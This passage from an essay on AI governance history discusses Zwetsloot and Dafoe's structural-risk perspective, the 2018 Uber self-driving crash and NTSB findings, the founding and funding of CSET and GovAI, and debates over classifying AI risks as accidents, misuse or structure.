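Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the First World War to show that the problem was older than AI. European armies relied on trains to reach the front, and their general staffs had prepared interlocking timetables years in advance. A country that mobilised late risked defeat before its troops arrived, and one that mobilised only part of its army could disrupt the timetable for the rest. Germany planned to beat France before Russia was ready, so Russian mobilisation gave it a reason to attack in the west at once. The historian A. J. P. Taylor popularised this explanation in *War by Timetable* (1969). If this explanation is right, the trains helped turn a crisis into a general war even though they ran as intended.

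Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered. One objection is that governments understood the risks they were taking. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to expand and accepted the risk of a great war to do so. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, argued that statesmen knew mobilisation meant war and did not lose control to their generals.

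Another objection is that much of the rigidity came from the plans. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead of west, and Moltke told him it was impossible. Hermann von Staabs, a general who had worked on the army's railways, later wrote a book to show that it could have been done. The railways made careful timetables necessary, but the German staff chose to have only one when, in 1913, it stopped preparing a separate plan for a war in the east.

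The result of the agency test depends on whether Fischer or Taylor is right. A less ambitious German government would have removed much of the danger if Fischer is right, but would still have faced the same deadlines if Taylor is. The example therefore explains clearly what a structural cause would be, but it is weak evidence that such causes are powerful.

### What happened in Tempe

The other half of the structural perspective concerns how existing incentives and institutions affect the way people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated it with the death of Elaine Herzberg. A self-driving Uber test car hit her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

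Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, federal investigators then reported that the car had detected Herzberg about six seconds before hitting her but had not slowed down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers had disabled the braking because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

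The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, finished its investigation of the crash nine months after the article appeared. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports only part of this account. Data from the car show what its software did.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
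|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Discarded her earlier positions at each change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Treated it as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
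| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The system detected Herzberg early but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported, when the investigators released their documents, that its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The technical explanation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set aside was therefore partly right. In a simulation by Uber, a later version of the software recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

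They were right that Uber had deliberately limited emergency braking, which it did in two ways. Uber's own software waited a second before braking hard, because the company worried about false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, and by then it was too late. The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

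The evidence for the pressure on engineers is weaker. The NTSB mentioned neither competitors nor the chief executive in its 19 findings. This does not disprove the motive, and two details are consistent with it, though neither shows what the engineers were thinking. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one, which it said let it put more cars on the road. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved the radar problem and left Volvo's brakes on, so the technical obstacle was not permanent.

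### Three ways to explain the crash

If the crash is viewed as an accident, the remedy is better engineering. Uber's software needed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, keep an object's location history when its classification changed, and brake even when braking could only lessen the impact. Uber later made all these changes.

Misuse fits less well, because nobody wanted to hurt Herzberg. The closest thing to it was the behaviour of the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules, and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

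The agency test seems to point to the operator, since changing her behaviour alone would probably have saved Herzberg. But another operator might have become distracted on another night. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails. Uber seldom checked its cabin videos, yet in less than a year those checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objected that the NTSB had recognised that attention inevitably fades after dozens of routine laps, but had still put the operator first and treated Uber and Arizona as mere contributors.

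The structural explanation goes further back, to why Uber tested this way and why nobody stopped it. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). He was criticising one organisation, which had no safety division and had made its head of operations responsible for safety. A better-run Uber might have prevented the crash without any change in the market.

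The strongest evidence for a structural cause is weak regulation, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not use in their argument. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before they tested cars with an operator inside, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor. The federal government asked developers to submit safety assessments but did not require it. Only 16 had done so by November 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Reforming Uber or punishing its operator did not change these rules, so more than a year after Herzberg's death, another company could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

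### Weapons and the missing regulator

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the main obstacle to changing companies' incentives within a country was usually that regulators lacked money and expertise. Between countries, the obstacle is the lack of any authority over all of them, which also makes value erosion hard to stop.

They quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such systems could fail dangerously, and he thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and were putting it at a disadvantage by "operating at machine speed". Making American weapons more reliable or testing them more would not remove the fear that a faster enemy would win. If both sides reason as Work did, each may build the weapons in advance in case the other deploys them first.

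Work's condition allows restraint, since a state that follows it will hold back as long as its rivals do. But the state would need to know what its rivals were doing, and a weapon's autonomy depends mostly on software that outsiders can't see.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The structural perspective brought together several older ideas. Dafoe had already used the phrase "AI systemic risks" in his 2018 agenda, where he thanked Zwetsloot, Richard Danzig and Matthijs Maas, among others. Danzig and Maas had both published related work that spring.

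Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, addressed the American military in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that technological superiority does not make a country secure, because deterrence discourages attacks but not accidents, and new technologies soon spread to countries that may be less careful with them. He predicted that complex and opaque technologies would produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Sabotage is a kind of misuse, so his list closely resembles the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe published nine months later.

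An emergent effect comes from the interaction of many parts and need not resemble anything the parts do alone. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, is a common example. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues attributed it to a spontaneous, five-minute mix of human and machine trading in *Financial Black Swans Driven by Ultrafast Machine Ecology*. But American regulators accused one trader of contributing to the crash with large orders he never meant to complete. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* asked whether a lone manipulator could have caused it. He may have misused the market, but his orders could do so much damage only if the market was already fragile.

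Danzig focused more on the loss of control over technology than on the incentives behind it. In Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), he said that error was as important as malevolence. The article's examples included Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test that was more powerful than its designers had estimated and exposed more than 600 people to fallout. Still, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he concluded that rivals would have to help one another avoid accidents, through shared controls, agreed ways of reporting problems, norms and treaties.

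In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow had already moved attention away from the last person to make a mistake. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that parts affect one another unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator light made it appear closed. Operators who trusted the light and misread other instruments reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Better training might have helped them, but Perrow expected that other combinations of small failures would still cause accidents.

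Helbing (2014) made a similar point about economies and societies. Once they become unstable, a small disturbance can start a chain reaction that nobody can stop, even with good intentions, information and training.

Perrow and Helbing explained why changing one agent may not help, but they wrote about how the parts of a system interact, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe put more emphasis on competition. This difference affects the remedy, because an engineer can loosen a tightly coupled system by adding spare capacity or separating its parts, but if a company loses customers whenever it pays for spare capacity, somebody also has to change the rules under which it competes.

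In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (April 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas criticised research on human extinction for concentrating on single events with an obvious path to disaster, such as a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI. They borrowed a distinction from the study of natural disasters. An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and the number of people living in them is the exposure. A city can't prevent an earthquake, but it can enforce its building code. Liu and colleagues wanted researchers to look for vulnerabilities and exposures in human societies too, since a civilisation might collapse without any single dramatic event.

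Vulnerability is a broader idea than structural risk. A society may be vulnerable because it stores too little food, which has nothing to do with competition or AI. But it raises a similar policy question. Someone who can't stop every hazard can still ask why one failure would do so much damage.

### A perspective, and its demands on policy

In their Lawfare article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to complement accidents and misuse, although the subtitle, "Accidents, Misuse and Structure", suggests three separate categories. They said that structural causes can lie behind events that look like simple accidents or misuse. The Uber crash counts as an accident, but some of its causes lie in the company's incentives and Arizona's rules. Adding up accident, misuse and structural risks therefore doesn't give a reliable total, because the same death may be counted more than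 once.

Almost any event can be called structural, because almost every event has some earlier social cause. The label is useful only if it comes with a specific mechanism and a change that would weaken it. "Competition caused the crash" is too vague to meet that standard, but "Arizona let companies test without a safety plan" meets it because the state could require a plan and later compare the results.

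Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew two conclusions for policy. The first was that social scientists and historians should join the discussion. People working on misuse already consulted experts on other technologies with harmful uses, such as biotechnology, and people working on accidents consulted engineers. Social scientists had long studied how climate change, segregation and war can come about without anyone wanting them. The economist Thomas Schelling, for example, modelled households that are happy to live in a mixed neighbourhood but move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Their moves can produce almost complete segregation. Real cities also became segregated because governments and banks discriminated on purpose, and historians can help work out how much each cause contributed. But few social scientists other than economists had paid much attention to AI, and they would need technical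 colleagues to tell them what the systems could do.

The second conclusion was that governments and companies should spend more time on shared norms and institutions. Many projects to make AI beneficial involved a single company or country. A company can fix its own biased algorithm, but acting alone doesn't help when anyone who does so falls behind. An effective agreement needs the shared rules and verification that Dafoe had discussed in his agenda, as well as a credible punishment for cheating. Because such agreements are difficult to reach, Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought work on them should start early, before a crisis forced countries to argue about how to negotiate as well as what to agree on.

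Such agreements have precedents. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), attempts to control the spread of technologies in peacetime as well as their use in war date from 1945. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, because a country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might feel safe enough to strike first. It shows that rivals can recognise a structural danger even in a defensive technology. But it had only two original parties and restricted large radars and launch sites that satellites could see, and the United States withdrew in 2002. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has lasted longer. Industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, so countries could comply without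 giving up refrigerators.

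## CSET and the later course of the founding groups

On 28 February 2019, Georgetown University in Washington announced a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy was giving it $55 million over five years, more than forty times the combined value of the four early grants for Dafoe's research and his group. CSET would study how new technologies, starting with AI, affect national and international security, and would advise policymakers. Georgetown described it as the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy.

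CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018.

### The case for the grant

*Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced Open Philanthropy's grant for CSET on the day of the launch. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected calls for government action to become more frequent if AI kept improving quickly. Spending programmes or regulations could then greatly change how much good or harm AI did, but in 2019 nobody could foresee which details would matter. This was a reason to fund advisers who would be in place when the decisions came, instead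 of campaigning for one policy. Matheny said at the launch that demand for policy analysis of AI had already "grown much faster than the supply".

Open Philanthropy agreed with Danzig's *Technology Roulette* that people who work on national security and foreign policy often focus too much on technological superiority, as if being ahead made a country safe. A leading country can still have accidents, or end up in an arms race or a crisis that tempts each side to strike first. Open Philanthropy counted accidents and these emergent effects among the most important risks of advanced AI, and thought that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

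Finally, Open Philanthropy thought Matheny's team could get officials to listen. After private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, it believed they respected him. He had also worked in global health for years, and Open Philanthropy thought he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. It called CSET an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for a few very large successes.

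From the structural perspective, this argument has a weak point. Better advice changes what one government knows, which can help if American officials pursue superiority because they misunderstand the risks. But if they pursue it because they fear a rival that won't limit itself, they may understand the danger perfectly and still feel they have to keep up. Advice would then be useful mainly for negotiating shared limits.

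Open Philanthropy itself worried that advanced AI was so poorly understood that CSET might not yet have anything useful to tell anyone. It also worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security, and it thought heavy government involvement could do harm at that stage. It expected a new organisation to meet problems that nobody had anticipated. It also relied so much on Matheny that it said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

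Matheny left CSET after about two years to take a post in the Biden White House in March 2021. In 2022 he became head of RAND, a much older and larger research organisation. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million in January 2021, and it gave $38.92 million more that August, after Matheny had left. Together with its earlier grant, this brought its funding for CSET to almost $102 million.

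The worry about early regulation now looks dated. In October 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. When Congress considered barring states from regulating AI in 2025, three of CSET's own staff wrote in The Hill that a ban would stifle innovation and even endanger national security, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### Graduates, chips and contracts

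Dafoe's 2018 agenda consisted mostly of questions, many of them about systems that did not exist. CSET's aims were closer to those of an intelligence agency. It would assess what other countries were doing, give officials briefings and reports with practical options, and train people for government posts. Dewey Murdick, who ran its data science, had managed programmes at IARPA, and William Hannas, its lead analyst, had studied Chinese science and technology for the CIA's open-source unit. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had closer ties to the Oxford group. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate.

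CSET's work differed from Oxford's only in degree. At GovAI, Ding had used Chinese sources and built an index to compare countries, and Zhang had run surveys. But Ding translated some of his documents himself, while CSET could employ translators and data scientists.

*Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), which Zwetsloot wrote with three colleagues after joining CSET, addressed the fear that American universities were training the country's rivals. They reported that around two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields came from abroad, as did more than half of the American AI workforce. But more than 80 percent of the foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed there. On these figures, a visa rule meant to keep knowledge from China would mostly turn away people who would have worked for American employers. The report therefore favoured making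 it easier for graduates to stay. The figures don't show how much harm the few who leave might do, which may depend more on what they know than on how many they are.

The following spring, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained in *AI Chips* (2020) why specialised hardware mattered to national security. A chip designed for AI can be tens or even thousands of times more efficient than an ordinary processor at AI calculations. Khan and Mann compared a thousandfold advantage to 26 years of normal improvement in processors. A country with only old chips could in principle train the same system, but it would need far more time and electricity. The United States and a few allies dominated the production of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, so together they could restrict other countries' access.

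The United States imposed such restrictions on China in October 2022, and Khan later worked on technology policy at the White House. The paper's influence is hard to judge, because officials had other advisers and other reasons. The policy also partly conflicts with the funder's original concern. Denying chips to a rival may keep a dangerous technology in fewer hands, but it is also a way of pursuing superiority, and the rival will probably see it that way.

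CSET also studies what armed forces buy. Helen Toner's CSET staff profile lists a comparison of procurement records that the American and Chinese armed forces published between April and November 2020. In 2025 CSET's researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to identify the Chinese military's suppliers. They found newer vendors alongside the traditional state-owned contractors, and two of the centre's fellows concluded that cooperation between China's military and its civilian companies was now a reality. Public contract records don't show whether a product works, and they are unlikely to include the most secret purchases. CSET reported that the 2025 study informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China.

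In April 2025 CSET named its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The title reflects the outlook that the 2019 grant was supposed to temper. Yet CSET kept working on the risks that had worried its funder, publishing a series of introductions to AI safety and a brief on the rising cost of AI accidents. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on automating AI research. The experts disagreed strongly, so CSET's staff tried to identify where they agreed and what data might settle the rest. Nobody outside CSET has measured whether such work made officials care less about superiority.

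The centre grew quickly, to more than 50 full-time staff by July 2022, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. CSET's *Our Team* listed about the same number in mid-2026, excluding non-resident fellows and affiliates. Murdick led CSET after Matheny. Toner replaced him as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and had become executive director by the following summer. Her plans for 2026 included more work on the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, and the most advanced AI systems.

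### GovAI leaves Oxford

GovAI began to separate from Oxford in 2021, when DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both positions and that the group's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment, so the group decided to become an independent non-profit. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gave as further reasons that administration would cost less outside the university and that most of the group's members already worked elsewhere.

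Dafoe was to remain a co-leader of GovAI. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of one helped to run it. Regulation could affect the share price of Alphabet, which owns DeepMind. GovAI answered that it would keep researching regulation, and that its earlier work had seldom judged whether there should be more or less of it. It said that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, and that neither industry, policy nor academia would have a majority on the board. The reader also wanted a rule against accepting money from certain companies.

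Withdrawal by people with a conflict of interest works for a single decision, such as whether to publish a ranking of laboratories. It does less to protect the choice of topics, because if no one proposes a paper, there is no decision to withdraw from. GovAI later published a policy on conflicts of interest. Dafoe became president, and Garfinkel became acting director and is now executive director.

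In its first years outside Oxford University, GovAI was a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that also housed 80,000 Hours. It counts 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its expenses almost doubled that year, to $11.9 million, and it ended the year with 40 full-time staff. In 2018 it had employed five full-time researchers. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and held its first fellowship in Washington that October.

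GovAI's research now deals more directly with current decisions. It says its central concern is the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. In 2025 its staff advised AI companies on their safety policies and studied how to regulate developers who modify other companies' models. They also compared the costs of building a data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found them similar.

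Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism illustrates the change in method. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test scores do not measure how many people might die. Righetti considered a case in which AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar central estimates but were very uncertain. The figures therefore look more precise than they are, but critics can see which assumption to dispute, which was harder with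 the agenda's broad warnings.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, which GovAI had left, closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This account comes from the institute's closing statement, which blamed "administrative headwinds". Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* quoted Sandberg's harsher phrase for the same years, "gradual suffocation".

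Both descriptions come from the institute's side. Oxford called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution, according to *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a LessWrong discussion whose author called this a non-statement. One explanation in the discussion puts some of the responsibility on the institute, comparing FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole. On this view, an organisation that grows in size or influence must also adapt its relations with its neighbours. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, called FHI one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world", and such a place was never likely to fit easily into a philosophy faculty.

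The closure affected governance research less than it would have in 2018, because GovAI had left in 2021, after the freeze began. After leaving, GovAI could hire and raise money, while its former host could not. If Oxford had let Dafoe hold both posts, the group might have stayed under the faculty's restrictions.

### Into laboratories and governments

Few of the early researchers are still where they were in 2019.

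| Researcher | Position around 2018–2019 | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Director of GovAI | Joined DeepMind in 2021 |
| Jade Leung | Researcher and project manager at GovAI | OpenAI; then chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser |
| Markus Anderljung | Project manager at GovAI | Stayed at GovAI; also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |
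| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, after FHI | Left OpenAI in 2024 and founded an institute for outside audits of AI companies |
| Jack Clark | Led policy work at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Remco Zwetsloot | GovAI affiliate, then CSET | Founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | Adviser on AI in the Biden White House |
| Jeffrey Ding | GovAI | Professor at George Washington University |

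The posts that researchers went on to hold are the best available test of Dafoe's view that governance research is valuable mainly for the experts it trains. Some of these posts are senior, but holding them does not show what the researchers changed, or whether someone with different training would have acted differently.

GovAI's figures on its younger recruits have the same limitation. It received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025 and accepted about 80 people. About 60 percent of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But people chosen from so many applicants might have found such jobs anyway, and GovAI gave no figure for similar applicants it rejected. Given the number of applications, the shortage of places that Flynn described in 2017 seems to persist, although many more organisations now hire people.

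Toner's time on OpenAI's board tested what a governance researcher can do inside a company. She joined the board in 2021 while still working at CSET. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a CSET paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot. The New York Times reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had objected to the paper. In November the board dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Toner then left the board.

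She had a vote, expert knowledge and, on paper, the authority to remove the chief executive, but the board lacked the support of the employees and investors on whom the company depended. The formal safeguard failed when most of the people it was meant to restrain opposed it. Insiders may still be able to influence smaller decisions, which attract less resistance.

### Criticism of a single donor network

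Many of these people worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into the funder's influence in Washington, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came from Silicon Valley billionaires, and Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, after which Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic.

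Zwetsloot's Horizon Institute ran the fellowship at the centre of the Politico article. *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post by an effective altruist, summarised the article as implying that the fellows might sympathise with the big laboratories or concern themselves with distant risks. The poster thought the article made effective altruism look shadowy. A commenter took part of the criticism more seriously and asked whether donors who seek influence inside AI companies create problems elsewhere. The commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had argued that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they fear losing influence.

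At least part of the influence that Lazzaro called covert was disclosed. Open Philanthropy published the size of its first CSET grant, its reasons, its doubts, and the fact that Toner used to work for it. One of those doubts was about too much regulation, which doesn't suggest a plan to push regulation through. But publishing a grant does little to help a voter who doesn't know that a foundation is paying a senator's adviser, and an early preference for light regulation would have suited AI companies too.

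In response to questions about its donors, CSET says it works independently of "government, funder or ideological perspectives". *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, reported that every fellow who had completed the institute's programme had stayed in policy or public service. This answers a suspicion that the fellows were only passing through government. It also means that any views they share remain in Washington after the fellowship ends.

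In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) focused more on how a community comes to agree than on particular grants. They used "AI safety" broadly, for a network held together by effective altruism, concern for the very long-term future and the study of existential risk. They called this network an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and studied how it sustained itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. In their opening example, a student joins a group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and reads the community's papers in her spare time. She then realises that this community has informed major decisions in her personal and professional life.

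Much of this fits the founders of AI governance. Brundage wrote a careers guide for 80,000 Hours, Flynn posted his advice to effective altruists online, and FHI's researchers helped run the best-known survey of AI forecasts. Their common culture weakens their agreement as evidence, because experts who read the same essays and depend on the same funder do not form their views fully independently. Their conclusions may still be right. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argued that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths as well.

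Ahmed has since linked the field's sense of urgency to hostility to China. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents her as arguing that much of the urgency comes from fear that an authoritarian rival will build general AI first. Her argument fits some of CSET's output better than GovAI's beginnings, since Ding wrote his first report partly to correct exaggerated accounts of Chinese strength.

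The dependence on a few donors also caused practical problems. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became one of the movement's largest funders. A political committee he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn, who had co-founded Dafoe's first research group, in a congressional primary in Oregon. Flynn lost, and the spending became an issue in the campaign. That November Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and its grant-making fund dissolved.

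*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers document their claims, share their results and disclose the outcome of attempts to break their systems, so that people outside a closed community can challenge its work without first earning its trust. CSET already does some of this by publishing data tools that anyone can use. These practices are harder to apply to CSET's private briefings and closed workshops, or to the advice that GovAI gives companies, because officials and executives may speak openly only if nobody publishes what they say.

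Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, remains an important funder of GovAI. By July 2022 it had given the group nearly $3 million, about four-fifths of the funding listed in the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. In 2025 GovAI listed it first among its funders, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which also have a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

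CSET's list of donors for 2025 includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. The list covers only gifts made that year, so earlier grants may still have been paying some of CSET's costs. The two largest donors were Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, which each gave $1 million or more. Danzig made a small gift. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips whose export CSET studies, gave less than $15,000, too little to matter to a centre with about fifty staff. The Google.org gift is more of a concern, because CSET advises governments on an industry in which Google is one of the largest companies.

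## How the taxonomy has been used and revised since 2019

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mainly about policy, but the idea of structural risk also reached people new to the field. A participant in a 2023 LessWrong discussion recalled first seeing the term in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, which was on the curriculum of the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. Lawyers also used the idea. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, divided risks into accident, misuse and structural risks, and said that organisations building or using AI needed to manage them. This is difficult for structural risks, because they largely remain even when a company tests its products and closes abusers' accounts.

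As the term "structural risk" spread, people used it in different ways. Some meant a perspective on risk, others meant a category of risk, and a few treated it as a quantity, asking how much of the total danger from AI was structural.

### Causes and outcomes

Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone tried to clear this up in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, drawing partly on a talk by Zwetsloot. They stressed that structure is primarily a perspective. Since anyone can look for the incentives behind any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They suggested asking how much incentives matter to a particular risk, and whether changing those incentives would reduce the risk more than another measure would.

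They also separated structural causes from structural outcomes, a distinction the 2019 article had made in different words. A structural cause is an incentive that affects how people build or release AI. For example, researchers gain reputation by publishing, so they may release a language model that somebody else uses to produce misinformation. The resulting harm is misuse with a partly structural cause.

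In a structural outcome, AI changes other people's incentives, and the final harm need not involve AI. For example, AI might speed up advances in biotechnology that a terrorist then uses to make a biological weapon. Clarke and Whittlestone called such cases "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". These risks are easy to miss because someone investigating the attack may find no AI system that failed or that the attacker used.

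Some risks in both groups are neither accidents nor misuse. One is Christiano's story of people who gradually hand control to machines because they would otherwise fall behind. Others overlap with the older categories, which eventually made Clarke doubt whether the scheme was worth having. In a later comment on the post, he wrote that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence, bad incentives or some mixture, and that people should keep all three in mind. Labelling a risk by the cause that is "mostly" to blame requires a way to compare the causes, and nobody had supplied one.

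### The argument over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger attacked the older categories themselves. He thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like the risk from climate change. To him, "accident" suggested a harm that nobody could have predicted, and "misuse" suggested a villain who wanted it. He expected something in between, in which developers knowingly accept some danger in return for a large personal gain.

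The law already has words for this middle ground, and Krueger illustrated his post with a slide about them. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed the main ones:

| Legal term | What the person knew or wanted |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance of harm |
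| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

Dividing harm into accidents and misuse leaves out the three middle rows or forces them into a category that fits badly. In the Uber crash, for example, engineers had limited the car's emergency braking, and another commenter found it hard to believe they had not realised this would make the car less safe. If they did realise, the crash was not clearly an accident.

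Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Krueger that people do blame companies for accidents. Many people hold Boeing responsible for the 737 MAX crashes, which everyone calls accidents. Shah thought the word "structural" removed blame, because it implied that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

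Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the distinction for a practical reason. When he told people that AI might kill everyone, they often assumed he meant that someone would use it to do so, even after he repeatedly explained otherwise. He needed a word for cases in which the people who switched the system on did not intend that outcome. But he agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover everything. Two countries might each tell an AI system to win a war, and the fighting might wipe out humanity even though both systems followed their instructions and neither government wanted that result.

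The participants never agreed on what "accident" implies. One pointed out that road-safety specialists have been abandoning the word because it seems to excuse the driver. Byrnes replied that the US government's commission on the Three Mile Island accident used it and still assigned plenty of blame. Krueger's complaint about the two categories holds under either reading of the word, because a company that already knows about a danger doesn't need an engineer to discover it. It may need a law or a lawsuit that makes ignoring the danger expensive.

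### Four later lists

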